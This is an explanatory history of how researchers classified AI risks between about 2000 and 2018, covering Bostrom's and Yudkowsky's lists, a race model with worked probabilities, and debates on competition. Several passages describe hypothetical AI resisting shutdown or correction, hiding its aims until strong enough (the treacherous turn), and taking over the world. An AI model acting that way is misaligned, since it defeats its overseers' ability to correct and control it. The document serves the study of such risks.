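# How AI risks were classified before the accident, misuse and structure scheme of 2019

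## What a classification of AI risk has to do

A classification of AI risk groups the ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm. Researchers and officials use such schemes to check for dangers they have overlooked and to match safeguards to problems. The best-known scheme dates from February 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguished accidents, misuse and structure in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Accident risk comes from AI systems behaving in ways their makers or users did not intend. Misuse risk comes from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Structural risk arises because AI changes incentives and competition, or because these shape how people build AI. It can exist even if nobody errs or means harm.

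A version of this division, here called the 2019 triad, became the common one. Between about 2000 and 2018, a small group of writers had already tried to sort the same dangers by other rules. Some produced taxonomies, which are classifications with stated sorting rules, and some produced catalogues, which only list cases. Most were looking for pathways, the sequences of causes by which an AI system becomes dangerous or does great harm.

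### The writers and the machine they had in mind

Concern about AI risk predates the field that studies it. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) trace the idea from Good to Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay raised the possibility of human extinction, and they call most of the thinking before 2000 extremely speculative. The astronomer Martin Rees was harsher at the time, placing Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

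Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. It later turned to studying the dangers, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and brought the arguments to a wide public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A few other names recur in the history of classification: Kaj Sotala, who wrote for MIRI and later for the Foundational Research Institute; Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville; and Alexey Turchin of the Science for Life Extension Foundation. By 2018 the companies OpenAI and DeepMind also had safety agendas. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) compared the agendas of the time in *AGI Safety Literature Review* and found that only the Future of Life Institute's was broad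 enough to cover legal, economic, political and military consequences, while the rest concerned the machine and its design.

The machine in question was usually a maximiser. Its makers give it a goal, and it picks the action with the best expected result for that goal. Bostrom's standard illustration is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. It resists anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping means fewer paperclips. It does all this without malice and without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. Changing the task to "make one million and then shut down" does not obviously help. In Burden and colleagues' retelling of the argument, the machine can never be quite certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep counting and to convert the planet into counting equipment.

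No general AI agent existed when the early schemes were written. The AI systems that Everitt and colleagues could point to in 2018 played Atari games and board games or drove cars, each within its own domain. Language models, which learn to predict text and then perform many different tasks on written instruction, became prominent only afterwards. Most of the early schemes therefore describe a machine derived from theory, and a jump from specialised tools to a general agent with few steps in between.

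### Basic concepts

Narrow AI is capable in one domain or a few. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) treats this distinction as binary for simplicity, but allows that the real boundary might not be so clear. A superintelligence far exceeds people in practically every intellectual field. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) excludes the chess computer Deep Blue from this definition because it was smart only at chess. It also excludes the scientific community, which achieves things no individual could, because nobody can hold a conversation with it and it is not integrated enough to count as one intellect.

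Good's explosion is now more often called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each version is better at making the next. The period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it is the takeoff. Writers distinguish a soft takeoff, which is slow enough for people to react, from a hard one, but disagree on where the line falls. Sotala and Yampolskiy count a takeoff as hard if AI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades, so a three-year takeoff could be hard by the first definition and soft by the second.

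A treacherous turn happens when an AI behaves well while weak and turns against its makers once it is strong enough. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, and the sponsor grows happier as the AI improves. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is not yet strong enough to do this unopposed, it has reason to hide the idea. Its good behavior up to then was real but does not predict how it will act once it is stronger.

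"Strong enough" has two common meanings. A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) added a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI with a decisive advantage could form a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counts a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as possible singletons, so the decision-maker need not be a machine. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several powerful AIs or AI-equipped groups compete.

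The terms for bad outcomes need the most care. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, but authors set different thresholds. Sotala and Yampolskiy set theirs at ten million deaths or more. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, count only human extinction or the end of civilisation, so a disaster that killed fifty million people would qualify only under Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering that has occurred on Earth.

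Much early writing told a single story: a team builds AGI, it becomes superintelligent, it escapes, and it takes over the world. Each added step makes such a story less probable. Five steps that each have an 80 percent chance, given the steps before, have a 33 percent chance of all happening. A disjunctive argument instead holds that disaster could come by any of several routes, so each added route makes disaster more probable. Five independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a 23 percent chance that at least one leads to disaster. That figure depends on the routes being independent, but the reasoning explains why some authors wanted to list many pathways and therefore wanted a way to organize them.

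### One crash under different rules

Suppose an investment firm has built a program that trades shares on its own to maximise each day's profit. A rival is about to launch a similar one, so the managers release theirs a month early and skip the last round of stress tests. One afternoon, when investors are nervous, the program starts to sell. Other firms' programs respond to the falling prices by selling too, and the exchange's automatic trading halt comes too late. The market loses a third of its value in twenty minutes, and several banks fail within the week. This case is invented but plausible. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the finding that rapid automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010.

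| Sorting rule | Question | Where the crash goes | What the label suggests fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Who or what made the system dangerous? | Mistakes by its makers | Design and testing |
| Time | When did it become dangerous? | Before deployment | Checks before release |
| Capability | How able is the system? | Narrow AI | Limits on automated trading |
| Combination of events | What had to happen together? | A chain of four events | The weakest link in the chain |
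| Outcome | How bad is the result? | Below a global catastrophe | Bank reserves and rescue plans |
| 2019 triad | Accident, misuse or structure? | Accident, with a structural cause | Testing, and rules that slow the race |

Several of these entries could easily change. If investigators discovered that an engineer had planted the selling rule to profit from the fall, the cause would become sabotage and the triad's label misuse, even though the twenty minutes of trading were identical. A scheme that sorts risks by time has to say whether it dates the flaw or the harm, because here the flaw existed before deployment (before the firm put the program to its intended use) and the damage came after. The treacherous turn makes this problem much worse, because the flaw may be in the system for years without any visible sign.

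Capability is the easiest thing to establish here but perhaps the least informative, since the label "narrow AI" leaves out the rival's launch date. Classifying by outcome, with a threshold of ten million deaths, would exclude the crash unless the bank failures led to a depression and the depression to a war.

The combination rule keeps the most detail. The disaster needed the early release, the first wave of selling, the other programs' response and the late halt. If these were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, all four would occur together once in ten thousand trials. But they are unlikely to be independent, because competition that pushes one firm to skip its tests probably pushes the others too. Fragile programs are then common across the market, and the true figure is far higher. A diagram of the four events can leave this out unless its author thinks to include competition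 as a shared cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted structure to draw attention to such causes, and they offered it as a complement to the other two perspectives, so they would not have objected to a double label.

### Tests of a taxonomy

Researchers have asked before what makes one classification scheme better than another. In computer security, Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted a taxonomy to give every flaw exactly one place, as biology does for a species. They showed that two security flaws each fitted in more than one place under all three of the existing schemes they examined. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen (2023), in *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*, drew seven qualities from 324 publications, including mutual exclusiveness (categories do not overlap), comprehensiveness (every case has a place) and reliability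 (different people file the same case in the same way). Of 270 software engineering papers that proposed taxonomies, only 56 showed signs that their authors had considered any such quality.

In principle, it is simple to prevent categories from overlapping. The designer picks a series of yes-or-no questions (did anyone intend harm? did the flaw exist before release?) and gives each combination of answers its own category. Three questions make eight categories, and nothing can fall into two of them. Six questions make sixty-four, most of which will stay empty, and the scheme becomes hard to remember. More questions also make it less likely that two readers will classify a case the same way. If they agree on each question nine times in ten, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all six only 53 percent of the time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield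 and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open problem whether categories for AI incidents can be exclusive and complete without becoming too coarse to be informative.

The obvious way to measure a scheme's comprehensiveness is to apply it and count the cases that fit no category. This is impossible for catastrophes that have not happened, so an author can only test the scheme on imagined scenarios, often the ones that suggested the categories, or on small real events that may not resemble large ones. Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on AI methods and drawn up before the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

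Researchers can measure how far people agree when they classify risks, at least for past events. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children and compared two coders' independent judgements on a sample of 150. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80. The coders reached 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on what had gone wrong. They agreed least where the boundary itself is disputed, such as between improper and malicious use, which is close to the boundary of misuse in the 2019 scheme. These coders had a written codebook and reports of real events, so people classifying a hypothetical superintelligence have less to go on than they did.

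The remaining test is whether a category points to a remedy. This is arguably the most important test for catastrophic risk, because the purpose is prevention. Avin, Wintle and colleagues argue in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* that a good classification shows where different scenarios converge and so helps to set priorities. Turchin and Denkenberger sort partly by who or what acts in a disaster, reasoning that this indicates where to aim prevention: at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

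The choice can affect which remedy an accident seems to call for. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Turchin and Denkenberger list the case under human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road, and say the clear lesson is to improve the car's ability to recognise pedestrians. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite later investigations which found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off its emergency braking, which better pedestrian recognition would not have restored. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive.

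## 2000 to 2014: the first lists of ways AI could go wrong

In the earliest lists, AI was one possible disaster among many. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) graded dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Risks that are both global and terminal are existential, and he divided these into four groups according to what becomes of humanity. The groups depend on the idea of posthumanity, a later civilisation with far greater abilities than ours.

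| Group | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone releases an engineered virus |
| Crunch | People survive but never reach posthumanity | A world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow and poor form | A human mind copied into a computer makes itself superintelligent and imposes its own tastes |
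| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses nearly everything of value | Competition eliminates the ways of life that people care about |

A badly programmed superintelligence appears in two of the groups. As a bang, it kills everyone because its makers mistook a subgoal for the final goal. For example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. As a shriek, it takes over and pursues its faulty goals, but the world goes on. Both outcomes come from the same mistake and have the same remedy, which is to get the goals right, so the distinction is little help to someone trying to prevent them.

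The scheme has at least one gap, even though each group includes an entry for "something unforeseen". If people died out slowly before reaching posthumanity, that would be too gradual to count as a bang, and it wouldn't be a crunch either, because a crunch requires human life to continue. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility only among the hazards he thought too unlikely to list as bangs.

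He ranked the bangs roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (here, tiny machines that copy themselves) came first and nuclear war second. The possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off came third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He also wanted superintelligence to come early. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with the other risks.

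### A joke about near misses

The first list devoted to AI alone was a joke that Yudkowsky posted to a mailing list in October 2003. *HUMOR* (Yudkowsky, 2003) contains a table in the style of a role-playing game. Players roll three ten-sided dice and look up the total to find out what happens when an attempt to build "Friendly AI" goes wrong. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI that benefits people and does not harm them.

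A roll of 3 produces an AI that treats anything anyone says as a wish and grants it literally. A 5 produces one that follows the will of the majority but counts animals, plants and complex machines as voters. An 18 produces one that carries out, in spirit as well as in letter, whatever a majority of the United Nations General Assembly approves. The AI in this last case makes no mistake, and the joke is that its makers thought they wanted this. The most likely totals of the three dice are 16 and 17, at 7.5 percent each. On a 16, the AI explodes and injures anyone within thirty metres. On a 17, it announces that its machines will permeate the Earth in seven minutes, and then nothing seems to happen.

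The mildness is odd because players reach the table only through a critical failure, the worst kind of roll. A forum post also titled *Humor* reproduces the rules, under which an ordinary failure at Friendly AI destroys the world. One commenter suggested that a project can fail this strangely only if its makers got part of the problem right. The table is a catalogue, with no sorting rule beyond the dice, but it illustrates a serious point. An AI can be wrong about whose wishes count, how to read them or what to do when they conflict, and fixing one of these does not fix the others.

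### Philosophical and technical failure

In a chapter for a book on large-scale disasters, Yudkowsky made his first attempt at a rule for sorting AI risks. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) said that he had found no major works on the subject to cite. The chapter, published in 2008, divided failed attempts at Friendly AI into two kinds.

In a philosophical failure, the makers want the wrong thing, so successfully building what they want does not help. Yudkowsky's example is a programmer who builds an AI to implement communism, or any other favourite political system. Many early communists expected communism to make workers happier, richer and less tired. That was a prediction about the world, and a capable AI should be able to revise it, just as it could discover that the Earth orbits the Sun even if its programmers believed the reverse. But the programmer has made communism the AI's goal, instead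 of the better lives that communism was expected to bring. The AI may learn that communism does not improve lives and still have no reason to stop implementing it.

In a technical failure, the code does not do what its makers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. But it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees alone on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

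He then applied the lesson to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers to build what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. While such a machine is weak, it can make people smile only by doing useful things for them, so the design appears to work. Once it is far more capable than its makers, it could get a higher score by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, and it could resist correction.

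Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which rewards supply an AI's motives, with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. In a mailing-list message that June, Hibbard added that the smiley-face example did not demonstrate a general problem. His point has some force, since a machine able to rebuild the galaxy could surely tell a person from a drawing. Yudkowsky answered that the AI is the code rather than a reviewer of it, and that knowing what its makers meant gives it no reason to care. A better classifier would eliminate the smiley faces, but the machine would still pursue whatever the classifier scored highest, which might be something else that nobody wanted.

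Philosophical and technical failures are hard to separate. The communist programmer had a reasonable goal, to make people happy, but went wrong in turning it into a program. Yudkowsky called the case a philosophical failure but blamed it on a lack of technical knowledge. The division is more useful as two questions to ask about any design: whether we would be content if it worked exactly as planned, and how we know that it will.

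### Bostrom's later categories

AI next appeared in Bostrom's 2011 typology of information hazards, which lists the ways information can do harm and includes an "artificial intelligence hazard". Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, quotes its definition: a computer-related risk that comes mainly from the program's cognitive sophistication rather than from the machinery it can control at the outset. The definition would cover a program that has only a text screen and persuades its operator to connect it to the internet, but not a factory robot that crushes a worker.

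This definition separates AI from other dangerous machines, but it does not divide AI hazards into kinds and leaves open who is at fault. The same typology has neighbouring entries for failures and for misuse of information infrastructure. These resemble the later categories of accidents and misuse, but Bostrom did not divide the AI entry in that way.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three "malignant" failure modes, which leave nobody a chance to try again. One is perverse instantiation, in which the AI satisfies its goal as stated but in a way its makers never intended. For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. Forbidding that solution leaves the AI free to find another, such as stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

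Infrastructure profusion can happen even when the goal is harmless and the AI understands it correctly. An AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved statement about prime numbers, might convert the solar system into computing hardware. Mind crime takes place inside the computer. To understand human psychology, for example, an AI might run simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, make them suffer and delete them afterwards. A project could commit mind crime on an enormous scale without its AI doing anything harmful in the outside world.

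Perverse instantiation, infrastructure profusion and mind crime all have forerunners in the earlier lists. Literal wishes and smiley faces are examples of perverse instantiation, and the calculating device of 2002 is an example of infrastructure profusion. Mind crime appears as result 22 of the joke table, in which the people an AI imagined turn out to have been real. They outnumbered all humans who ever lived by a thousand to one, and they died when the AI stopped thinking about them. The book's categories are better defined than the jokes, but they still overlap. A galaxy of smiley faces, for example, involves both a perverse reading of the goal and a vast amount of construction. Bostrom also observed that a malignant failure requires a good deal of success first, because a project has to produce a powerful AI before that AI can end the world.

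### A survey that sorted remedies

By 2013, people had proposed so many solutions that the solutions needed classifying too. Sotala and Yampolskiy published their survey as a technical report that July, and a journal version followed. They sorted the proposals into three groups. Societal proposals concern how society responds to AGI: regulating research, giving it up, integrating AGIs into society, merging with machines, or doing nothing. External constraints limit what a finished system can do, such as by confining it to an isolated computer. Internal constraints are built into the system's design. They include making the AI an "oracle" that only answers questions, and value learning, in which the AI works out what people value instead of following a written formula.

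The list includes "do nothing" because serious people recommended it. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied by comparing AGI to asteroids. Even if a civilisation-threatening asteroid hit every hundred thousand years, the chance of an impact would be less than 0.1 percent per century, yet most people accept that asteroid defence is worth studying. They thought AGI was considerably more likely than that to arrive within a century. They favoured regulation, merging with machines, confinement, oracles and built-in motivational weaknesses for the medium term, and value learning and human-like designs for the long term.

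Sorting by remedy made the survey easy for newcomers to use, but it obscured the fact that whether a remedy works depends on the cause of the harm. Confinement may help a careful owner whose AI has bad goals, but it does nothing against an owner who wants to let the AI out. The survey had limited itself near the start to AGIs that behave in unexpected and harmful ways even when their owners mean well. A reader who looks up "confinement" sees its technical difficulties and has to supply that assumption about the owner.

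### Malice and competition in the early lists

Nearly all of these texts make that assumption. Yudkowsky gave a reason for it in his draft, which was that few people would deliberately destroy the world, so the worry is that somebody will do it by mistake. This is plausible, but it covers only people who want destruction. A government that wants power over its rivals, or a criminal who wants money, may use a dangerous system without wanting the world to end. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), the book in which the chapter appeared, reflects the same assumption in its table of contents. It lists AI under "unintended consequences", with climate change and physics experiments, and puts nuclear war, biotechnology and nanotechnology under "hostile acts".

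Bostrom's 2002 list shows the same contrast. It has separate entries for deliberate and accidental misuse of nanotechnology, but the entries named for superintelligence describe only programming errors. Deliberate use of superintelligence appears under another heading, "repressive totalitarian global regime", where a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a world government. The machine does exactly what its owners want, and everyone else lives under their values. Bostrom also warns that accident and intent can blur, because an arms race may push a technology into military uses that make serious accidents hard to avoid. He applies this to nanotechnology and nuclear weapons, but it fits AI equally well.

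The survey has only one paragraph on malice, about AGIs that give their owners overwhelming power or help them plan military operations and political takeovers. Neither the joke table nor the three failure modes of 2014 require a malicious builder. People at the time noticed that the field was narrow. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, argued that the Singularity Institute had made a fundamental error by neglecting the political process needed to make AI safe. Yampolskiy, whose 2015 matrix had a separate column for malicious design, wrote that most safety work still dealt with systems made dangerous by poor design.

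Early work on AI risk also considered competition among many AIs, so it is less accurate to say that the early lists covered only one AI at a time. That description fits the failure modes of 2014, but the book that lists them also has a whole chapter on multipolar outcomes and discusses races between projects. It fits the 2002 article even less well, because one of the two whimpers that Bostrom thought had significant probability is about competition. He set out the argument in eleven steps in an appendix. Machine intelligences and minds copied into computers can reproduce almost instantly, so they evolve fast. Some spend part of their resources on what he calls hobbies, which people value but which bring no competitive advantage, and they are outcompeted by those who spend nothing on hobbies. A society that subsidises its hobbyists falls behind societies that do not, so the only reliable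 protection may be a singleton that can set rules for everyone.

This story is closer to the structural risk of 2019 than to anything else on the early lists, because nobody in it makes a programming error or intends any harm. Bostrom wanted it to be a major consideration in long-term strategy. But he set it in a posthuman future, among minds that already existed, and said little about the companies or states that would build them.

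Sotala and Yampolskiy saw a strong economic incentive to automate more and more work, and expected that society could come to depend on AGIs it could no longer replace, even without a sudden takeoff. A slow takeoff would give people more time to correct mistakes, but it would also allow several AGIs to compete, and those least constrained by goals such as respect for human values might win. They therefore thought a solution would have to make most AGIs safe, "perhaps even 'nearly all'", or keep the rest from doing considerable harm.

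## 2009 to 2018: races and several competing AIs

In Bostrom's 2002 argument about hobbies, competition causes harm after powerful minds exist. From 2009, a few writers asked what competition would do while people were still building such minds. They started from a dispute about regulation. Some authors wanted governments to slow AI research until it was safe. Others replied that this would fail because governments compete, citing the failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

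### AI compared with the bomb

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison in a long abstract for a book on the intelligence explosion. They thought the danger was that AI would speed up all other research. They were not much worried about robot soldiers, because a state that lags slightly in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the American monopoly did not settle the Cold War. But if an intelligence explosion made progress fast enough, a rival only months behind could lag by many generations of technology, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely.

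A second difference is that AI could cause a catastrophe during development, before anyone decides to use it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether a test would ignite the atmosphere, but their rough calculations suggested this was extremely improbable. There is therefore little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger risk. An AI accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go to the winner, so each state has a reason to accept more risk than is good for them all. Shulman and Armstrong added that the states with the most optimistic or careless view of the danger would be most likely to take the lead. The first project to succeed would then tend to be one that had underestimated the risk.

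They thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. Building a bomb takes rare materials and large equipment that is hard to hide, whereas AI research seemed to need only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout a country. A state caught cheating on a nuclear treaty can be punished later, but one that secretly produced an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore any punishment.

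### A model of the race

The 2011 abstract mentioned a mathematical model of a risky race. A simple model of such a race appeared in October 2013 in a technical report, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with all values equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

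The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The easiest case to work out is the one in which every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by *d* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must choose a safety level lower than *s* − *d*. If it does so by the smallest possible margin, it wins an AI that works with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, and this is also the value of winning. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Overtaking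 therefore pays if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can prevent this by choosing *s* = *d*/*e*, the highest level of safety at which the second team gains nothing by taking fewer precautions. If *d*/*e* is greater than 1, the leader takes full precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80 percent of the time. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. The most capable team always wins in this version, but a close rival still makes a disaster more likely.

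To get an overall probability, take two teams whose capabilities lie between 0 and 1. Small gaps between them are more common than large ones (a gap of *d* has probability density 2(1 − *d*)), and the average gap is one third. At *e* = 1 the leader's safety level equals the gap, so it averages one third too, and the probability of disaster is two thirds, or about 0.67. At *e* = 0.5 the leader takes full precautions whenever its lead is at least 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. For the rest we integrate the risk, 1 − 2*d*, over the possible gaps:

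∫ (1 − 2*d*) · 2(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 0 to 0.5, = 5/12, or about 0.42.

The general formula that Armstrong and colleagues derived gives the same two results. Both depend on setting µ to 1, so neither is a forecast. At that value, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. The danger falls if capability matters more than this, and no team takes any precautions if capability hardly matters.

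### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out two other cases. In one, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. In the other, no team knows even its own, which they thought was close to the real state of AI research, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

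| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Only its own | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Every team's | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In every column, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Teams without this information can only choose a level of safety that suits the average race. Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard. More knowledge does not always increase the danger, though they wrote in their abstract that it does. At *e* = 0.5, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the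 report that this can happen.

Adding teams makes disaster more likely throughout the table, but it can make disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, two teams have a disaster in about 2 percent of races and five teams in about half a percent. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge was generally more useful than splitting them up. They also recommended building trust between rivals and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

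### When nobody wins outright

The model ends when one team wins. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published a year later, also considers multipolar outcomes, in which no single team wins. Bostrom compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. If machines can do everything that people do, wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. People who own capital might become very rich, at least at first. But digital minds could multiply until most of them earn barely enough to keep running. In the extreme case, Bostrom imagines a technically brilliant civilisation with no conscious beings left to benefit from it.

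Scott Alexander's 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes how an ordinary economy might keep growing but stop benefiting anyone. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change increases profits. Eventually a fund run by software owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies.

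Alexander doubted parts of this. He reasoned that the first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to companies that sell to people, so human wants should still drive the chain. He saw two ways this could fail. Two companies might accidentally form a closed loop, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to mine steel. Or each of a hundred layers of companies might serve the layer below it slightly wrongly, so that the errors add up. He also expected superintelligence to arrive too suddenly for such an economy to develop. The essay is therefore better evidence that people had thought of the danger than that they considered it likely. Nine years later, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) listed much the same process among five catastrophic risks from AI. In its version, competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions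 to AI systems that each do what their users intend, until people no longer control their society.

### Military accidents and talk of a race

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, brought a similar concern to military planners. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the think tank CNAS, he argued that technological superiority is not the same as security, because superior weapons may deter attacks but do not deter accidents. Rivals soon copy new technology, often with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets, and each new system can interact with all the others in ways nobody planned. He recommended that the United States help its opponents keep control of their systems, because an AI system or a virus they release by accident could harm Americans too. "Error is as important as malevolence," he told Breaking Defense for *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control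 AI* (2018).

Danzig argued that the danger grows as more states acquire the technology, whoever had it first. Unlike the 2013 model, his argument does not depend on a race that someone wins. He expected "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage", which is close to a three-part classification. But his emergent effects come mainly from interactions between complex systems, whereas structural risk in the 2019 scheme comes from incentives.

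*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Either could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. The description alone could plausibly have these effects because a state that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too, even if the belief is false. In a presentation the next year, Ó hÉigeartaigh described many separate AI competitions with changing leaders and suggested that a different kind of race might begin once AGI seemed imminent (slides published by the Future of Life Institute, 2019).

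Later reporting supports the warning about rhetoric. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It quotes the policy researcher Samm Sacks on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article also cites evidence that the idea of a race misrepresents China's AI priorities.

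### The model's assumptions and later evidence

The 2013 model assumes that safety always slows development. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader objected that teams may need some kinds of safety to make a system work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator. The objection is reasonable for everyday reliability, since few customers want a product that fails unpredictably, but it is weaker for the treacherous turn, because the dangerous system performs well at first. The 2013 model also simplifies the race by offering a single prize at the end. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, each with a small reward for the fastest participant, and a far larger prize for whoever completes the last. This is closer to an industry that sells each new AI system while it develops the next.

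Early writers also mostly expected the racers to be states. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay by the Center on Long-Term Risk, predicted that governments would probably come to dominate AI development and quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI as agreeing. When Shulman and Armstrong posted their abstract, a reader asked whether a race between corporations also deserved attention. That question has proved more relevant than much of the discussion about states, since private companies still build the leading systems in 2026.

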